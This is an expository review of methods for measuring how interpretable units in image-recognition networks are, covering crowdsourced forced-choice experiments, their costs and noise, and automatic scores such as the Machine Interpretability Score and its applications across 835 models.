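In the nine-model study, Zimmermann and colleagues paid $2.79 for a task of about 11 minutes, aiming for $15 an hour. They paid everyone who finished, including those whose answers they later discarded. With Amazon's fees, the experiment cost around $12,000, which is about 9 cents per answer collected, or 16 cents per usable answer.

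The team estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000, assuming about 12 cents per answer. At 16 cents, the cost would be closer to $33,000. Both figures cover only one small network and one kind of explanation.

In their later article on automatic scoring, Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that using people to test 835 models, which have over 70 million units, would cost more than a billion dollars. This is consistent with the earlier study's cost of about $16 per unit ($12,000 for 767 units), but that cost includes the synthetic images and the harder versions of the task. At the $3.60 per unit implied by the GoogLeNet estimate, the total would be about $250 million, which is still unaffordable.

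Synthetic images require extra computation. For most models, generating them for 100 units took 25 graphics processors about 12 hours, or about three processor-hours per unit. Finding natural exemplars for all units takes only one pass of the photographs through the network.

### The noise ceiling

Noisy human scores also limit how well researchers can evaluate methods of predicting them. Even a method that predicted every unit's true score perfectly would not match the measured scores exactly, because the measured scores depend partly on chance. The highest correlation with the measured scores that any method can be expected to reach is called the noise ceiling.

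To estimate it, Zimmermann and colleagues treated each unit's measured score as its true chance of a correct answer. They simulated 30 answers per unit, calculated new scores from them, and repeated this 1,000 times. The resulting ceiling was 0.82. In a simple model, the ceiling depends on how much the true scores vary compared with the noise:

ceiling = σ_true / √(σ_true² + σ_noise²)

The square of 0.82 is 0.67, so about two thirds of the variation in measured scores reflects real differences between units, and the other third is noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.07, the true scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.10.

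This ceiling is approximate. Measured scores are more spread out than true ones because chance raises some and lowers others, so treating measured scores as true makes the ceiling too high. The simulation also assumes 30 independent answers. If answers to the same image set are correlated, the scores are noisier than in the simulation. But part of that noise comes from the images themselves, and a method that analyzes the same images could predict it.

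The team's automatic score already reached a correlation of 0.80, so these data can hardly show whether a new method is better. By the formula above, collecting 100 answers per unit would raise the ceiling to about 0.93, at more than three times the cost.

### More units or more answers per unit?

Researchers who want only a model's average score can estimate it more precisely by spreading the same number of answers over more units. In the nine-model study, 2,520 answers covered 84 units. With the pilot's standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the average is 0.15 / √84, or 1.6 percentage points. The same answers could instead cover 2,520 units, with one answer each. A single answer is either right or wrong, so its standard deviation is 0.40 at 80% correct, but the standard error of the average falls to 0.40 / √2,520, or 0.8 percentage points. This calculation ignores differences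 between participants.

One answer per unit reveals almost nothing about any particular unit, so researchers can't use such data to identify a model's clearest units or to test a method that predicts unit scores. Covering 2,520 units with synthetic images would also take thousands of processor-hours.

Colin and colleagues tested this choice in a pilot with 80 single units of DINOv2. They used the average from all the data, 0.5555, as the reference. They then drew 200 smaller samples for each design and measured how much their averages varied. Some designs used fewer units, while others used fewer images and ratings per unit. The answer counts in the table are based on the assumption that the full data had ten images per unit and three ratings per image, as in the nine-model study.

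| Design | Answers | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 units, all ratings | 2,400 | 0.5555 | not applicable |
| 10 units, all ratings | 300 | 0.5586 | 0.0291 |
| 30 units, all ratings | 900 | 0.5541 | 0.0142 |
| 60 units, all ratings | 1,800 | 0.5552 | 0.0057 |
| 80 units, 1 image, 1 rating | 80 | 0.5475 | 0.0376 |
| 80 units, 1 image, 3 ratings | 240 | 0.5484 | 0.0278 |
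| 80 units, 10 images, 1 rating each | 800 | 0.5509 | 0.0083 |

Colin and colleagues point out that 30 units gave a more stable average than three ratings of a single image. This is a poor comparison, because the 30 units needed almost four times as many answers. Designs with similar numbers of answers support their conclusion better. The standard deviation was 0.0083 with 800 answers spread over all 80 units, and 0.0142 with 900 answers on only 30 units.

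The result for 60 units looks more precise than it is. Those units make up three quarters of the 80-unit reference group, so their average has to be close to the group's average. The reference group includes only some of the model's units, and its average is uncertain by about 0.01, judging by how much the smaller samples varied.

In the main study, the team paid 440 participants $2.95 each, or about $1,300 in total before platform fees. That is roughly 22 cents per feature, compared with $16 per unit in the nine-model study. The tasks differ, but most of the saving comes from collecting fewer answers about each feature.

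### Rating descriptions on a well-chosen sample of images

Researchers can also save money by choosing more carefully which images people see. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this for explanations in words, such as "lizard". Earlier studies showed raters a unit's most activating images and asked whether a description fit them. Raters would then judge "animal" a good description of a unit that responds only to lizards, because every top image shows an animal and they would not see that the unit is inactive for photographs of dogs.

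Oikarinen and colleagues therefore measured how well a description matches a unit's activations on all N images of a dataset. For each image i, let a_i be the unit's activation, and let c_i be 1 if the image contains what the description names and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the correlation between the two:

ρ = (1/N) · Σ (a_i − μ_a)(c_i − μ_c) / (σ_a σ_c)

Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. The activations come from the network, so raters only have to mark which images contain a lizard. Unlike participants in the forced-choice task, they don't need to understand the unit, so the score measures the description rather than anyone's understanding.

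One rating of one image cost 0.4 cents, so three ratings of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images the team used would cost $600 for a single description. Rating only a few randomly chosen images doesn't work well, because most things appear in few of the images. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a lizard, a random sample of 90 images contains no lizard 91% of the time.

The team's solution was importance sampling, which favors informative images and then corrects for having favored them:

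1. SigLIP, the model that matches images with captions, estimates how likely each image is to contain a lizard.
2. The computer rescales the activations and these estimates so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and multiplies the two values for each image.
3. It draws images with a probability q_i that is proportional to the size of this product, plus a tiny constant so that no image is ruled out.
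4. Raters label the chosen images.
5. Each label counts with a weight of (1/N) / q_i. An image that was 50 times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw therefore gets a weight of 1/50.

In theory, the best sampling probabilities would use the true labels, but finding those required raters, so the team used SigLIP's estimates instead. Because of the weights, errors in these estimates mainly add noise to the result rather than bias. In simulations and with real raters, this method needed about 30 times fewer images than random sampling to reach similar accuracy.

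### Correcting for raters' mistakes

To measure how often raters were wrong, the team had nine people label each of 300 images for five units with clear descriptions. The error rate was about 13%, which is a serious problem for rare things. If one person looked for lizards in all 50,000 images at that rate, they would find about 44 of the 50 images with a lizard, but would also wrongly mark about 6,500 images without one.

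The team used Bayes' rule, which combines the ratings with a prior, an initial estimate of how likely the image is to contain the thing. If α of m raters say yes, η is the error rate and π is the prior, then

P(yes) = π(1 − η)^α η^(m−α) / [ π(1 − η)^α η^(m−α) + (1 − π) η^α (1 − η)^(m−α) ]

With two raters and an error rate of 13%, two yes answers multiply the odds by (0.87 / 0.13)², or about 45. Two no answers divide the odds by 45, and one yes and one no leave them unchanged. The team tried two priors, one of 1% for every image and one set to SigLIP's estimate, limited to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

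| Ratings | Simple average | Prior of 1% | SigLIP's estimate is 50% | SigLIP's estimate is 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two yes | 1 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| One yes, one no | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Two no | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The last column shows that when SigLIP's prediction is confident, two people who both disagree with it hardly change the result. The scores with this prior therefore come partly from SigLIP rather than from human judgments. The formula also assumes that raters make mistakes independently and equally often on every image, which is doubtful when two animals look alike.

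With SigLIP's prior, the team needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy. With the fixed prior, Bayes' rule did about as well as a majority vote. For each description in the main study, they used 90 images and two raters, at a cost of 72 cents. In the test with real raters, this setup gave an average error of about 12% of the true correlation when the team used SigLIP's prior and 16% when they used the fixed one.

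They tested 1,000 combinations of a unit and a description for $720 in total. They estimate that simpler methods would have cost $108,000 for similar accuracy, which is 30 · 5 = 150 times as much. The factor of five depends on letting SigLIP influence the labels. Without that influence, the saving is about 30-fold.

### How the five explanation methods scored

Five methods generated the descriptions of 100 random units in a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of a vision transformer. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to pick a matching phrase from a list, and INVERT picks a label from the dataset. Describe-and-Dissect uses language models to describe a unit's top images. MAIA is a language-model agent that can also create and edit images to test possible descriptions. Linear Explanations, by Oikarinen and Weng, describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, here limited to one.

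The table gives the average correlation between descriptions and activations.

| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Transformer, fixed prior | Transformer, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
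| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. It may have had an unfair advantage because it used SigLIP to learn its descriptions, and SigLIP was also used to choose the images and supply one of the priors. However, SigLIP's prior raised the scores of all five methods, and Linear Explanations also led with the fixed prior. That lead was small. On ResNet-50 it was 0.02 over Describe-and-Dissect, and each average has a standard error of just over 0.01.

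Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the methods based on language models did worse because they look only at the most activating images and produce overly specific descriptions. Even the best average correlation, 0.238, accounts for less than 6% of the variation in a unit's activation, although rater mistakes probably lower the correlation somewhat. Crowd workers may also favor simple descriptions. One task asked them to select every image of a ground beetle and suggested an image search for anyone who didn't know the term.

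Human ratings can cost less than generating the explanations being rated. MAIA's descriptions of 200 units cost about $181 to generate, mostly in fees for a commercial language model, while the ratings for each method cost $144.

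## Can an automatic score replace human raters?

Testing a single unit with human raters cost about $16 in the nine-model study, so researchers have tried to replace the raters with software. Zimmermann and colleagues published their IMI data partly for this purpose. They hoped developers could eventually use an automatic score to train more interpretable networks.

Most of this software assumes that people should be able to see what a unit responds to if the photographs that activate it look alike.

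### An early index based on similarity

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, took the five images that most activate a unit and averaged the similarity of all pairs:

index = average of sim(x_j, x_k), over all pairs of the top five images

Their main measure of similarity was LPIPS, which passes two images through a trained network and compares the activations in several layers.

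Klindt and colleagues used the IMI data to test whether similarity predicts people's choices. Their software compared each query image with the nine strongly activating references and chose the query with the closest match. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its agreement with participants' choices for ResNet-50 reached 0.71 in early layers and was lower in later ones. This result gives modest support to the simulated choices, not to the index itself. They preferred the index because the simulated participant got nearly every trial right for many units, which made those units hard to compare.

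They then searched for interpretable combinations of units in an early layer of another ResNet-50, trained to sort small images into ten categories. They used K-means clustering to group images that produced similar activations, and treated each group as a direction in the space of activations. The clusters had a higher index than single units and combinations found with PCA, NMF or a sparse autoencoder.

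Clustering, like NMF in the human experiments, has a built-in advantage on a measure of visual coherence. The clusters also score higher than single units in untrained networks, so a higher index doesn't show that the network learned the combinations.

Klindt and colleagues applied the same analysis to brain recordings. In one dataset, macaques viewed 1,379 images while researchers recorded from 449 sites in a part of the brain involved in recognizing objects. The images for each cluster had more in common than those for single sites, and some clusters seemed to represent faces, keyboard keys or round objects. In brain scans of eight people, clusters also carried over better across people and sessions than single measuring points did. But nobody asked people to interpret any of these clusters, so the claim that they are more interpretable depends on software that had predicted human choices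 only moderately well, in the early layers of one network.

### How the Machine Interpretability Score works

In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues introduced the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), which simulates the whole forced-choice task, including the weakly activating references. It measures similarity with DreamSim, which combines several vision networks that its developers trained further on human judgments of image similarity. DreamSim compares two images by turning each into a list of numbers and calculating the cosine similarity of the lists, which lies between −1 and 1.

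In each trial, q₊ and q₋ are the strongly and weakly activating query images, and E₊ and E₋ are the two sets of nine references. The software calculates the average similarity s between each query image and each set. It then works out how much better each query image fits the strongly activating references:

Δ₊ = s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)

Δ₋ = s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)

The larger Δ₊ is compared with Δ₋, the easier the trial should be. A sigmoid function σ, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, converts the difference into a probability of choosing correctly:

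p = σ( α · (Δ₊ − Δ₋) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A unit's MIS is the average of p over 20 trials with different images. The constant α controls how quickly the probability moves away from 50%. Zimmermann and colleagues chose α so that the scores covered about the same range as human scores for a random 5% of the units in the IMI data. They fitted nothing else to these data, so there was little risk of tailoring the score to them.

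The published value of α is 0.16, but with it the formula can't produce the published scores. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so Δ₊ − Δ₋ is at most 4 and the score is at most σ(0.16 · 4), or about 0.65, yet some units have an MIS of 0.99. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel give the same formula and value in the February 2024 preprint, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. The software may divide by 0.16 instead of multiplying, which would give scores in the right range, but neither version of the article says so.

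Suppose that it does, and that the trial with the pheasant and the mailboxes produces these invented similarities:

| Query image | Similarity to strongly activating references | Similarity to weakly activating references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pheasant | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Mailboxes | 0.22 | 0.32 | −0.10 |

Then Δ₊ − Δ₋ is 0.30, and the probability of a correct choice is σ(0.30 / 0.16), or 0.87. Multiplying by 0.16 instead of dividing would give 0.51, hardly better than guessing.

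Computing the MIS for all the units of a model took less than an hour on average on one graphics processor. The network has to process the photographs only once to find each unit's images, and the computer can store and reuse DreamSim's numbers for every photograph.

### Does the score match human answers?

Across the models in the IMI data, the correlation between the average MIS and the average human score was 0.98. Across individual units it was 0.80, close to the noise ceiling of 0.82, so most of the remaining disagreement could be noise in the human data.

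The correlation across units is the more convincing of the two, as a comparison of three similarity measures shows:

| Similarity measure | Correlation across models | Correlation across units |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.98 | About 0.5 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |

LPIPS predicts the scores of single units poorly but does as well as DreamSim across models. One reason is that averaging over many units removes most of the errors. Another is probably the choice of data. There were 14 conditions because two of the nine models had been tested in several settings. People did much worse in the harder versions of the task, so a measure can get a high correlation just by separating easy versions from hard ones. In the standard task, the nine models scored so similarly that the human data can't reliably rank most of them. The correlation of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence that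 the MIS can rank ordinary models.

Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to make predictions before collecting any answers. They calculated the MIS of all the units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that people had not yet judged, and picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each network. The highest-scoring units had an average MIS of 0.99 in both networks, and the lowest-scoring units averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. They then recruited 236 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for the usual task.

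People did best on the units with the highest MIS and worst on those with the lowest. Randomly chosen units from the earlier study fell in between, and the differences were significant. The correlation across the new units was 0.85.

This is strong evidence that researchers can use the MIS to find a network's clearest and most confusing units, at least for this task. But the 0.85 correlation comes from units at the two ends of the scale, where a high correlation is easier to reach, so we can't tell much from it about how well the score orders the units in between. The evidence for those is the 0.80 correlation for randomly chosen units.

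The score also worked fairly well for feature visualizations. With the same settings, the correlation across models was 0.95.

### What 835 models show about accuracy

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, all trained at least partly on ImageNet and nearly all from a public library called timm. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest.

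The models differed mostly in their worst units. The best units reached about 0.95 in nearly every model, but in some models a second group of units scored only slightly above 0.5. The models with the widest spread included several versions of ResMLP, a design that uses neither convolution nor attention. A low average can therefore be misleading, because it may come from a minority of incomprehensible units in a model whose other units are as clear as those in other models.

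More accurate models tended to have lower scores. The correlation is −0.5 in the article's text and −0.54 in its plot, so accuracy accounts for between 25% and 30% of the variation in scores between models. The nine-model study had found no such relationship with natural exemplars, but nine models are too few to detect one of this size reliably.

In the 2026 experiments by Colin and colleagues, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and people's click scores across six models was −0.48, almost the same as in the automatic analysis. It was not significant with so few models, but it doesn't conflict with the automatic result.

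The tradeoff looks mild when we compare the models that offer the best combinations of accuracy and MIS. This table shows some of them:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| A version of ResNet-34 | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| A version of ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer B36 | 88.1% | 0.864 |

This version of ResNet-50 is 12 percentage points more accurate than GoogLeNet, but its MIS is only 0.007 lower. Two other entries in the published list, 0.985 and 0.39, lie far outside the range of the models' averages and are probably misprints.

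The 835 models also provide less evidence than 835 unrelated models would. More than a dozen are versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, and the most accurate models often share a design. The correlation could therefore come from differences between a few families of models rather than from accuracy itself.

### Layer type, position and width

With so many units, the team could also compare types of layer. Linear layers had the highest scores, followed by convolutional layers and then two common kinds of normalization layer. The differences were small but significant.

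Scores also depended on a layer's position. They started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily after that, and fell again in the last tenth. Wider layers tended to score higher than narrower ones in the same network, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

The published plots make these trends look stronger than they are. The team sorted the layers into groups by position or width and then correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual layers. An appendix gives the correlations without grouping:

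| Property | Layer type | Using group averages | Using individual layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later position | Convolutional or linear | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Later position | Batch normalization | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Later position | Layer normalization | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Greater width | Convolutional or linear | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Greater width | Batch normalization | 0.41 | 0.06 |

A layer's position explains about 15% of the variation between convolutional or linear layers, and its width about 7%. Zimmermann and colleagues take the width result as a hint that widening a network's layers could make it more interpretable, but warn that other properties may be responsible, such as position, since later layers are often wider. The result also compares layers within one network, so it doesn't show what happens when developers widen the whole network. The direct comparison of ResNet-50 with WideResNet-50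 found no noticeable benefit from widening.

The team also scored the elements of sparse autoencoders, which are learned combinations of units. In one layer of ResNet-50, the units averaged 0.854 and the elements of the best autoencoder averaged 0.922. In a GoogLeNet layer whose units already averaged 0.912, autoencoders made little difference. This suggests that learned combinations help most in layers whose units are hard to interpret, although nobody tested these elements with people.

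### Interpretability during training

To see how units change as a network learns, the team trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs, or complete passes through the training images, and calculated the MIS after each one. The score was already above 0.5 before training, when the units seemed to respond mainly to color. It rose to about 0.93 in the first epoch, mostly because of the later layers, and then declined for the rest of training while accuracy improved.

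Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colors and shapes, which help a little with labeling. A blue image, for instance, is more likely to show a fish. More complex features then replace them and are harder for people to recognize. Examples of units whose scores fell sharply fit this account.

By this measure, a network after one epoch is more interpretable than any of the 835 finished models. That may be true in the narrow sense that people could easily match its images by color, but its units are easy to interpret because they do so little. No one has tested people on the network at different stages of training. The score may also be less accurate for very simple features, because it was checked only against human data from finished networks.

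### What the score inherits from the task

The MIS imitates a task that people can sometimes solve by elimination, and its formula rewards elimination too. Rearranging the terms makes this clear:

Δ₊ − Δ₋ = [s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₋, E₊)] + [s(q₋, E₋) − s(q₊, E₋)]

The first bracket compares the query images with the strongly activating references, and the second compares them with the weakly activating ones. Both count equally. If the strongly activating references in the earlier example resembled both query images equally, the first bracket would be zero, but the second would still be 0.07, and the probability of a correct choice would be 0.61.

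People also use elimination, so this is not a failure to imitate them, but it limits what comparisons between models can show. In the control experiment by Colin and colleagues, people who could only use elimination scored 6.4 points higher for ResNet-50 than for a vision transformer, which is more than half the range of average scores across the 835 models. If elimination is generally easier with convolutional networks, it could raise their scores and contribute to the negative correlation with accuracy, because many of the most accurate models are transformers. Two models can't establish that, but researchers could easily check by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking and running the software again.

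DreamSim also compares whole photographs, while a unit may respond to something small, such as an eye. People can search nine photographs for a shared detail, but a measure of overall similarity may miss it. Zimmermann and colleagues show several units that people found much easier or much harder than the MIS predicted. They don't explain these cases, which could reveal systematic errors.

The human data cover nine models, only two of them vision transformers, whereas the 835 models include dozens of designs that have never been tested with people. Automatic scores have therefore reduced the need for human experiments to screen units, but human experiments are still needed to test the scores.

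### Other automatic scores

Some newer methods drop the forced-choice task and use only a unit's most activating images, which removes the chance to eliminate the wrong answer. *AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) proposes an odd-one-out test in which a similarity model, DreamSim or LPIPS, replaces the human participant. The test measures how consistent a unit's top images look. A second version measures how many different things a set of units covers. This helps in judging dictionaries, because one with a thousand elements for dogs could have very consistent images and still explain little of the network. The conference abstract reports no new comparison with people. It relies instead on the similarity models having been trained on human judgments, which is weaker support than the MIS has.

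*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of small details by first cropping each highly activating image to the part that matters to the unit. A model such as CLIP then turns the cropped images into lists of numbers, and the average list represents the unit. The method uses these lists to calculate how clear a unit is, how many unrelated things it responds to, and whether other units duplicate it. Users can also search a network for units that match a word, which a single interpretability score doesn't allow. But the method may miss patterns that CLIP represents poorly.

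*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares its monosemanticity score with human judgments. The score is high when the images that activate a unit resemble one another. In 1,000 questions on Amazon Mechanical Turk, people's answers about such images agreed well with the score. This shows that the score captures how similar images look to people, but not that people can predict what the unit will do.

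Different automatic scores can also lead to opposite conclusions. Chiaburu and colleagues analyzed a DINO model's activations for photographs of birds using both the monosemanticity score and a score based on how well a language model could predict activations from a written description. In every layer they tested, single units had higher monosemanticity than sparse autoencoder features but lower description scores. Depending on which score they used, a researcher could conclude that the autoencoder had made the model easier or harder to interpret. Deciding which score is the better guide would require tests with people.

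Another option is to have general-purpose AI models rate the images. In a pilot for *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, rated synthetic images for 100 sparse autoencoder features on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which of three methods had produced them. The people and both AI models gave the same method the highest average score, so AI raters may be good enough to identify a clearly better visualization method. But this result doesn't show that they agree with people about individual features.

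### Training a network to raise its score

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that developers could eventually train networks to have a high MIS, but nobody appears to have published an attempt. One obstacle is that the MIS depends on the network only through its choice of photographs. A tiny change in the network usually leaves the ranking of photographs, and so the score, unchanged, but ordinary training relies on calculating how such changes affect the score. The team therefore calls for an approximation of the MIS that changes smoothly.

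Such training could easily go wrong. The MIS uses only the 200 photographs at each end of a unit's ranking, together about 0.03% of ImageNet's training set. A network could learn a unit that responds extremely strongly to 200 photographs of goldfish, extremely weakly to 200 photographs of snow, and incomprehensibly to everything else, and the unit would still get an excellent score. Units that respond only to color would also score well, as the early stages of training suggest. Geirhos and colleagues had to build their deceptive networks by hand, but a network trained to raise its MIS might develop something similar without anyone intending it.

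Zimmermann and colleagues warn that people might design models that score very well but whose decisions remain obscure, and that mistaking a high score for a sign of trustworthiness could be a safety risk. A developer who trained a network on the MIS would have to test it with people, preferably on tasks that the score doesn't imitate, such as predicting a unit's responses to less extreme photographs or pointing to a feature in a new image.
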